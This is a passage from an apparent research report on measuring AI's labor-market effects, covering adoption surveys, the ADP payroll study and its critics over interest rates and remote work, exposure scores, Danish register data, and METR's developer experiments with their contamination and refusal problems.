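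The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Goldschlag reports its American result as 78% of firms, but Allen describes it as 78% of the labor force working at firms that have adopted AI. That figure includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. The figure for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, is 54%.

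So the comparable figures are roughly 41% and 54%, which is still a real gap. Executives may know more about their company's technology than whoever fills in a government form, or they may be more eager to look modern. Goldschlag cites an analysis by Bonney and colleagues in which the respondent's position in the firm could account for only a modest difference.

Surveys of workers disagree for similar reasons. The Pew Research Center found 21% using AI at work in 2025. It asked how much of their work people do with AI, and only asked those who had heard of AI in the workplace. The Real-Time Population Survey found about 41% using generative AI for work in November 2025. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, based on the household pulse survey of March 2026, reports that 55% had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. But 30% of those users had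 not used it in the past week, so about 38% of workers used it weekly, and about 13% used it daily.

Any of these figures can be a baseline if later surveys repeat the same question, but switching between them can mislead. A government that used the 9% figure for 2025 and a figure from a survey of executives for 2028 would find enormous growth even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

European countries have tried to avoid this by asking the same questions. Their statistical offices survey enterprises with at least ten employees for Eurostat, the European Union's statistical agency. The share using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, when Denmark had the highest share at 42%. These figures don't show that Europe is ahead of the United States, because BTOS includes the very smallest firms and its old question was narrower. But the common survey covers countries that are adopting AI at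 very different speeds, which gives researchers something like the staggered arrival of Facebook that Braghieri and colleagues used.

A yes-or-no question about AI use also becomes less informative as adoption spreads. The American Economic Association's summary cites the internet as an example. By the end of 2000, 89% of American businesses with 100 or more employees used it for basics such as email, but only 13% used it in more advanced ways, such as selling online. A survey that asked only about "internet use" would have found few non-users for comparison. With AI in search engines and office software, nearly every business could soon answer yes.

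How a firm uses AI already seems to matter more than whether it does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI if they used it across more business functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it. After accounting for those two factors, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job cuts. This is only a correlation, and it can't be checked later against a baseline that records only whether firms use AI.

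### Who uses AI for the same task

The best survey evidence on tasks comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026 asked respondents for their detailed occupation, then which of the ten most important tasks O*NET lists for it they regularly perform, and which of those they had used generative AI to help with. This avoids asking each person about thousands of possible tasks. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people who regularly do it who had used generative AI to help with it.

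Adoption was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and in tasks such as data analysis and writing. It was lowest in personal services and manual work. Task rankings stayed stable across survey waves, which suggests that the answers aren't just noise.

Bick and colleagues also compared their results with the exposure scores used in most research on AI and jobs. Exposure predicted 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, depending on the score used. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more. A study that assumes AI has reached the exposed occupations will therefore put many clerks in the wrong group. AI companies' records of user conversations also match the survey poorly.

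Their other main finding is that use is "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most tasks fewer than half of the people who do them use it. This makes effects easier to measure, though it won't last. In 2026 some people still do the same tasks without AI that others do with it, so a survey can record hours, output and pay for both groups. Early adopters may already have been faster or better paid (the pencil problem), but a survey that returns to the same people can record what happens when today's non-users start using AI.

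Bick and colleagues ask who uses AI for a task but not how long the task takes, and their earliest task data come from nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The National Academies suggest a regular task report, modeled on the monthly jobs report, to track which tasks people and machines are doing.

### Asking firms what AI did to them

Since a counterfactual is so hard to estimate, it is tempting to ask the people involved. BTOS has done so twice, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26. The question was how AI had affected the business's total employment over the past six months, and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, sets the answers side by side:

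| Answer from firms using AI | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Employment decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok takes this as unusually direct evidence that the overwhelming majority of firms using AI see no effect on their employment so far. That seems right for the winters in question. The fall from 2.6% to 2.0% in the share of users reporting job cuts is harder to interpret because the group of users changed, growing from about 5% of firms in the first round to about 18% in the second, partly because the question was reworded. As a share of all firms, those reporting job cuts rose from about 0.13% (2.6% of 5%) to about 0.36% (2.0% of 18%). Both shares are tiny, and the rewording accounts for some of the increase.

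The question also records only the direction of change, so a firm that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as one that cut two. The answers about tasks changed more. Among firms where AI had taken over some employee tasks, the share that answered "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, and the share that answered "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%.

Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable over time. When a firm has just adopted AI, its managers remember how things ran before, and little else has changed because of it. After a few years, the firm has reorganized teams, bought other software and hired different people, only some of it because of AI, and nobody can say which of these changed the headcount. The six-month window also misses earlier job losses. A company that used AI to shrink its support desk in 2024 and has kept it small since would correctly answer "did not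 change" in 2026, so the later round would not include those lost jobs.

Workers face the same difficulty when surveys ask how much time AI saves them. The household pulse survey asked people who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter answered less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, and 15% more than four, while 10% reported no saving and 3% said AI had made their work take longer. Someone who wrote reports without AI until last year can make a fair guess, but someone who started work in 2024 and has always used AI has nothing to compare with, and there will be more such people every year.

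These judgments are worth collecting now because they will lose their value, and so are predictions. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. On average, though, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In 2029 it will be possible to see which group was closer, but a survey taken then could not recover what either group expected in 2026.

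### What it takes to add a question

Adding questions to a federal survey takes time. According to the Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, a filing with the White House budget office, the second AI supplement was approved on May 29, 2025, on condition that the Bureau first finish testing the questions on respondents. The supplement went out on November 17, and the Bureau published the results on April 23, 2026, almost 11 months after the approval. That is fast for a government survey but slow for this technology, because most of the spread of AI agents happened during those months.

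Adding questions also tires respondents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) warns that a longer form could lower response rates on the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which only 7,000–8,000 businesses complete each month. The economists at the American Economic Association's session worried that budget cuts could threaten the Census Bureau surveys that provided all the representative information on businesses' use of AI.

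Nearly everyone who has studied the subject wants similar improvements. The first of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations is to ask about AI every year on the Annual Business Survey and in a BTOS supplement, using questions the Bureau has already tested. Others include adding AI questions to the CPS, making agreements for AI companies to share data with the agencies, and linking firms' answers about AI to records of their workers' jobs and pay. Beech notes that the Bureau keeps both the answers and the records but has not connected them. The National Academies describe research projects that have matched the Annual Business Survey to such records, so the remaining difficulty seems to be doing so routinely.

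Goldschlag would have the turnover survey ask employers how many hires and departures were due to AI. This would measure the size of an effect for which BTOS gives only the direction, though Goldschlag concedes that the answers would be useful only in the short run. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather leave the survey unchanged and have states add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. This would cover nearly all employees, but it depends on state governments and would take years. Since firms' own judgments are the evidence that will stop being useful soonest, there is a good case for asking Goldschlag's question now, even on a small sample.

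Progress in Washington has been slower than the agreement would suggest. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate the agencies' work, but in August 2026 Beech still described it as something the Department of Labor planned to establish. Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling BLS to track AI's effects on jobs, and nine senators from both parties then wrote to the agencies. Two bipartisan bills, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require new data collection, but both were still proposals in August. The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted three short monthly questions for the CPS, asking whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Because the CPS already records each person's job and hours, the answers would link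 AI use to outcomes for the same people.

Some of these improvements can wait. The Census Bureau can match a firm's 2025 answers to its workers' pay in 2028, provided it keeps both files. New questions are more urgent because nobody can go back and collect answers from 2026. The nearest deadline is for the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which BLS follows the same group of young people for decades. Interviews with a new group begin in 2027, and the questionnaire was already being designed by June 2026, with a pretest due this year. If the first round doesn't ask about AI, later rounds can ask these people what they use by then, but will have to rely on their memories of how they used AI when they started out.

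## Payroll records and job postings: when the period before AI ended

Payroll records depend less on foresight than surveys do, because every employer has to record whom it pays and how much, whereas a survey covers only what someone thought to ask. Some payroll companies also keep job titles. In August 2025, three Stanford researchers used such records to report that employment had fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other economists soon replied that the decline had started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Both sides have figures from before that date, but they disagree about which date to use as the baseline and about what would have happened after it without AI.

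### What the payroll study measures

ADP processes pay for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers translate each job title into an occupation, rank the occupations by an exposure score, and divide them into five groups. They also split the workers by age and compare each group's employment with its level in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

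Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell from an index value of 100 to about 89 by June 2026, while in the three least exposed groups it rose to about 110. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 21 points, or 19%, lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data show no general loss of jobs. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since they left exposed jobs no more often than before. Base pay hardly differed between the groups.

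The first versions of the study relied on a stricter comparison, within firms. For one age group, with $y$ as the number of workers at firm $f$ in exposure group $q$ in month $t$:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[y_{fqt}] = \alpha_{fq} + \beta_{ft} + \gamma_{qt}$$

The term $\alpha_{fq}$ accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and $\beta_{ft}$ accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract. $\gamma_{qt}$ then measures the change in more exposed jobs compared with the least exposed jobs at the same firms. The equation can't remove the effect of a shock to only some of a firm's occupations, such as a fall in demand for programmers unrelated to AI.

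### From 13% to 19%

The August 2025 version reported a relative decline of 13%, and a later one reported 16%. Both figures came from the within-firm equation, whereas the 19% comes from the simple comparison of 89 with 110. By the simple comparison, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Comparing the 13% with the 19% overstates the increase, because it suggests that the effect grew by almost half in a year.

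The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth moved the other way. About 30% of the sample had no job title, so the researchers now fill in missing occupations from the same worker's earlier or later records. They also improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores. With the first version's other settings unchanged, the estimated decline shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 (a log point is roughly 1%), which is small enough to be chance. In the next most exposed fifth, it grew from 10.5 to 12.8. The simple gap describes these firms well, but the estimate that allows for company-wide shocks depends a good deal on how the researchers assign people to occupations.

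The gap also shrinks when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. In the firms they can follow back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 9 points after this adjustment. The smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what college teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data don't show which is true.

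National figures are weaker still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 using the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, and found a gap of 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, against 13 in ADP's data. Results from the two sources are similar in professional services, information and finance (21 points and 23). They differ in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs grew 25 points faster in the survey but 7 points slower in ADP's data. ADP's sample includes relatively few young workers from those sectors, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explains part of the difference. The 19% therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

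### Postings, claims and interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing rules out AI as the main cause. In more than 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, they found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March. ChatGPT came out more than six months after the peak, and a version with the security guarantees that large companies want followed in August 2023. Yet almost half of the employment decline among the young software engineers and customer service workers whom the Stanford study highlighted had happened by June 2023.

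They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and fires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Older groups stay level because younger colleagues age into them. The Stanford researchers compare young workers with other young workers, who also age, so this effect can't produce their gap by itself. It would widen the gap if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, as the postings suggest it did.

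Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a similar date in unemployment insurance records. American states report each month how many people are claiming unemployment insurance and what kind of job they last held. Frank and colleagues used these reports to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation was claiming in each month from January 2015 to October 2025. This risk is usually much lower in AI-exposed occupations, such as computing, than in others, such as construction. The gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's launch.

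When they treated November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched, as the start of AI's influence and ignored interest rates, exposure to AI appeared to have a large effect after the launch. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond to interest rates, the launch explained almost nothing more.

Unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, so Frank and colleagues also analyzed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT was released.

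In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used existing estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, and found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to respond less. Construction, for example, responds strongly to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs did worse both in occupations that respond strongly to rates and in those that don't. However, the interest-rate estimates come from before 2020, mainly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not separate young workers from older ones, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies.

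In the reply, the researchers also conceded that the decline in their within-firm estimates became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Six months later, these estimates turned out to be sensitive to the occupation codes, which weakens the case for a start in 2024 as well.

Payroll records starting in 2018 fit two explanations of the decline in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office work continued through the pandemic, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It then fell about 30 points, roughly 13 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 17 after, which is about 5½ points a year before the release and 5 a year after. If the earlier decline would have continued anyway, none of the later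 decline needs to be attributed to AI. If the earlier decline was the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level, and the further 17 points need another cause.

The boom explanation seems more plausible, since a boom is visible in the data and the decline first returned exposed jobs to their earlier level. But the researchers could make this argument only because ADP had records going back to 2018. A series that started in 2021 would have shown only the decline.

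### Remote work

A third explanation is that employers find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted, when considered alone, that fewer new hires would be juniors. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same equation, remote work still predicted the decline, but AI's contribution mostly disappeared. They also found a similar shift toward experienced workers in 2023–25 among employers and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021–22.

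AI and remote work are hard to separate as explanations because the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be the easiest to do from home. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the evidence for telling them apart comes from exceptions, such as bank tellers and receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but hard to do from home. In the ADP data, young workers in exposed jobs that can't be done remotely also fell behind, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation.

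Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran Lambert and Schindler's equation on ADP's records and got the opposite result, with AI's contribution growing and remote work's disappearing. Lambert and Schindler took their data on hires from online résumés and defined a junior by position and work history, whereas the ADP version uses age. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

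The choice of baseline year affects this replication too. Using 2019, as Lambert and Schindler did, it finds that by 2025 the junior share of hires had fallen by 1.06 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. But the 2018 figure was already 0.43 points below the 2019 figure, so the fall measured from 2018 is only 0.63 points, about 40% smaller.

Other evidence also points to remote work. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate on the Liberty Street Economics blog that it can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in remote-exposed occupations and no consistent harm from AI exposure.

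The effects of remote work and AI may be connected. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that remote work turned routine junior tasks into something machines could read and take over. If so, an equation that attributes a decline entirely to remote work would miss AI's part in it.

### What an exposure score can and can't sort

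Most of these studies sort occupations with scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. A task counts as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The ADP study uses a version of the score that fully counts tasks a chat assistant could speed up by itself and half counts tasks that would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, scores 0.5.

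*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how exposure scores change with the method used. One team applied the same rules with three newer models as raters, and the models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Scores from different research groups correlate weakly, and some correlate negatively. The same occupation can therefore be in the affected group in one study and the comparison group in another.

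The main ADP result held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure scores. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10–13% with each. The result changes more with a score based on how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, classifies conversations by whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over the task, but showed no such pattern where they mostly use Claude for help. However, these classifications date from March 2025 and later, more than two years after the baseline month. If a company stopped hiring juniors for some other reason and its remaining staff then turned to Claude, the data would look much the same.

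A score fixed in 2023 is useful for following the same groups over time, but it gets less accurate as AI improves. Occupations that newer systems can help with, but GPT-4 could not, stay in the comparison group and contaminate it.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It combines five sources, three based on what AI could do and two on how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations rank as very high, including customer service representatives, whose jobs the bureau expects to decline 5% by 2035, and web developers, whose jobs it expects to grow nearly 4%.

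The categories should make studies easier to compare because researchers can now use one public list. But the three theoretical sources assume AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The categories are also relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, no occupation would move to a higher category. And if the bureau re-sorts the occupations in a later edition, researchers will have to keep using the 2026 list alongside the new one to avoid a break in their series.

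### What the dispute has settled

The records date the start of the decline differently, partly because they measure different things:

| Record | What it counts | When exposed occupations began losing ground |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Advertised vacancies | Spring 2022 |
| Unemployment claims | People out of work, by last occupation | Early 2022 |
| LinkedIn profiles | Graduates' first jobs | Classes from 2021 onward |
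| ADP payrolls, simple comparison | Employees aged 22–25 | Mid-2020, falling below the pre-pandemic position after late 2022 |
| ADP payrolls, within firms | Employees aged 22–25 | 2024 |

A fall in job postings takes time to reach payrolls, because a company that stops advertising jobs shrinks only as people leave. Critics have shown that November 2022 doesn't cleanly separate a period without AI from a period with it, since exposed occupations were already weakening. The Stanford researchers have shown that the gap in ADP's firms kept widening into mid-2026, after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain by the 2022 rate rises alone. Neither side has established how much of the gap AI caused.

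To decide that, researchers would need to know when each employer adopted AI, how much of its work is remote, and whom it hires, by age and occupation. They could then compare adopters with similar firms that have the same remote-work policy. They can't do this with ADP's data, because the firms are anonymous and nobody can match them to records of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states and found the sharpest decline where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other ways. Ideally, they would have frequent data on every job in the country, with the worker's age and occupation, since young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* reports that Lambert has also called for detailed data on AI adoption at work.

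### What Denmark can do

Denmark has most of this already. Its register of employees gives the earnings, hours, occupation and industry of every job in the country, every month since 2008. Every Dane also has a digital mailbox, which the statistics office can use to send surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, to answer questions about AI chatbots in late 2023, and did the same in late 2024. In the later round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. Because the office had drawn the sample from the register, the researchers could link every reply to that person's job history.

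One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Krueger could not make this comparison for computers. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Even daily users who reported large time savings showed no effect. Some users moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to change the average.

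Humlum and Vestergaard also found the decline in young workers' jobs in exposed occupations that the Stanford researchers had reported for the United States. But the decline did not come from the workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Employment and hiring, including of young people, changed by the same amount there as in other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the early decline, because it uses employers' actual adoption instead of an exposure score.

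The Danish comparison group was heavily contaminated, because around 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to encourage it. Daily use differed more, at about 7% in those workplaces and 28% in workplaces where the employer encouraged use and provided its own chatbot and training. The comparison would also miss an employer that stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work later. The data stop in December 2024, before AI agents spread and only months after the within-firm decline found by the ADP researchers became significant. Denmark still updates the register, so the study can be extended if someone keeps asking workers which AI tools they use.

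### The missing column in American wage records

The United States has a similar register, but it lacks workers' occupations. As Beech describes, employers send wage records to their state's unemployment insurance agency every quarter, and the states pass them on to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers. *The case for enhanced wage records* (Evermore and Raderman, 2026) reports that most states don't ask for the worker's occupation, place of work or hours. Tucker therefore had to compare young workers by industry in a 2026 Census Bureau working paper. The paper found a pattern similar to ADP's, but records sorted by industry can't distinguish a hospital's nurses from its billing clerks.

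The unemployment claims that Frank and colleagues used include occupation, which makes them a partial substitute. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) reports no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. But the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* explains that claimants describe their own occupations and nobody checks the descriptions. Claims also don't record jobs that companies never filled, which is how the ADP researchers think the gap arose.

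The National Academy of Social Insurance's *The Case for Enhanced Wage Records* lists Alaska, Connecticut, Louisiana, North Carolina and Wyoming among the states that collect more detailed wage records. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that added occupation to employers' reports, according to Citizen Portal's account of a public meeting. If the other states began in 2027, they would have a baseline for later changes, but none from before chat assistants or agents.

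Some data from that earlier period can still be recovered. The ADP researchers' method of filling in missing occupations from later records would work for someone who has held the same job since 2022. It would work badly for the young workers at the center of the dispute. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 is now about 27 and has quite possibly changed jobs, so their current occupation is weak evidence of their earlier one. The Census Bureau could also match wage records to the American Community Survey, which asks people their occupation, but the survey reaches only 1–2% of households each year.

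A better source is employers' own payroll systems, since ADP's records include job titles for about 70% of the workers in the study. States could ask employers once for the job titles of everyone on their payroll in, for example, November 2019, November 2022 and November 2025. That would produce counts by age and occupation from before the pandemic, before chat assistants and as agents began to spread, and researchers could link the data to the quarterly wages that states already hold. Employers would bear some cost, and the answers would be imperfect because companies use titles inconsistently and change payroll providers. Firms that have closed since 2019 could not answer, and more will close with each year of delay.

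## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

An experiment needs no records from before AI, because it creates its own comparison group. Researchers randomly assign each person or task to a group that may use AI or one that may not. The two groups are then alike on average in skill, in the difficulty of the work, and in things nobody thought to measure. If their results differ by more than chance would produce, AI caused the difference. The group without AI shows what would have happened without AI, which the payroll researchers could only estimate by making assumptions about interest rates and remote work.

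However, these experiments require that some people still be willing to do real work without AI when randomly assigned to. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran this kind of experiment on software developers twice, first in early 2025 and again starting that August. By the second experiment, many developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

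In the first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and split the larger ones into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. Because the draw came last, it could not influence which tasks went into the study. When allowed to use AI, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

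The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate adjusts for this, in effect using the forecasts as a baseline for each task.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. People's own estimates can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, so they can't replace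 a comparison group, and surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them should be interpreted with caution.

Becker and colleagues stress that their sixteen developers, who worked on code they knew unusually well, can't represent all programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It estimates a 66–79% probability that AI really slowed such developers down, so another trial with the same tools could have found a speedup. The comparison group was fairly clean, since Becker and colleagues found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, but they allowed ordinary search engines, some of which already used AI internally.

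### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began the second study in August 2025, a month after the call in *Nature* to start evaluating AI's impact. It had 57 developers, of whom 10 came from the first study and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, many of them smaller and newer than those in the first study. METR published the results in February 2026:

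| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero. METR did not present these figures as a measure of AI's effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, where they call the data an unreliable signal and explain why they are redesigning the study.

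More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, so it saves 18.5% overall. If the developer submits only the first 70, the experiment measures a saving of 5%. The coin toss still assigns those 70 tasks at random, but the estimate leaves out the tasks that AI helps with most. Developers who refuse to join have a similar effect, since they are probably the ones who gain most. METR therefore calls its estimate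 a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first study showed that they judged this poorly. They are unlikely to confuse a two-hour job with a 20-hour one, but they may well hold back tasks on which AI would have saved them little. The argument therefore makes its conclusion likely but not certain. METR also thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, though that minority includes the heaviest users of AI.

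METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made some people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the data can't separate that effect from the effect of the pay cut. The cut also makes the +19% and −18% estimates harder to compare, as do the improvement in the tools and the loss of six of the original developers from the comparison. If METR had offered the old rate to a random half of the new recruits, it could have measured how much higher pay reduced refusals.

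Task times had also become harder to measure. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

### What contamination costs

Selective refusal takes people and tasks out of an experiment. Contamination leaves them in the comparison group, but they use AI there anyway.

Suppose the average result without AI is $\mu$ and using AI changes it by $\tau$. Everyone in the AI group uses AI, and so does a share $c$ of the comparison group. The averages are then

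$$\text{AI group} = \mu + \tau \qquad \text{comparison group} = \mu + c\,\tau$$

and the difference between them is

$$(\mu + \tau) - (\mu + c\,\tau) = (1-c)\,\tau$$

The measured effect shrinks by a factor of $1-c$. The cost in sample size is greater. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of results between people. Putting $(1-c)\,\tau$ in place of $d$ gives

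$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\tau^2} \times \frac{1}{(1-c)^2}$$

The table applies this to a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Share of the comparison group using AI | Share of the effect that remains | Sample needed, relative to no contamination | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 390 |
| 13% | 87% | 1.3 | 520 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.8 | 1,090 |
| 80% | 20% | 25 | 9,800 |

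The 40% row roughly describes office work in general, since about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in late 2025. A rate of 80% is already plausible among programmers. A study that was feasible in 2023 can therefore become impractical even though the effect hasn't changed.

The formula also assumes that everyone in the AI group uses AI, which is rarely true. If only a share $a$ does, the measured effect is $(a-c)\,\tau$. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) checked for secret AI use among participants who were supposed to work without it. During the task, 31% of them left the experiment's web page. The answers of 6% showed direct evidence of AI, such as emojis or chatbot-style bullet points, and another 7% had suspicious jumps in word count, so the estimated contamination was 13%. Because some people in the AI group also didn't use their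 assistant, AI use differed between the groups by only about 70 percentage points, which doubles the sample needed.

Researchers who know $a$ and $c$ can correct for contamination by dividing the measured effect by $a-c$. This gives the right average if rule-breakers gain as much from AI as everyone else. But they may gain more, since people who expect a large benefit have the most reason to cheat, and contamination then shrinks the measured effect by more than the formula predicts. Dividing also widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make up for the missing participants.

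No such correction exists for refusal, because the experiment has no data on tasks that nobody submitted. A larger sample doesn't help either. In the 100-task example, a study of 10,000 similar developers would measure the 5% very precisely and still miss the 18.5%.

### Trials of how much AI helps people

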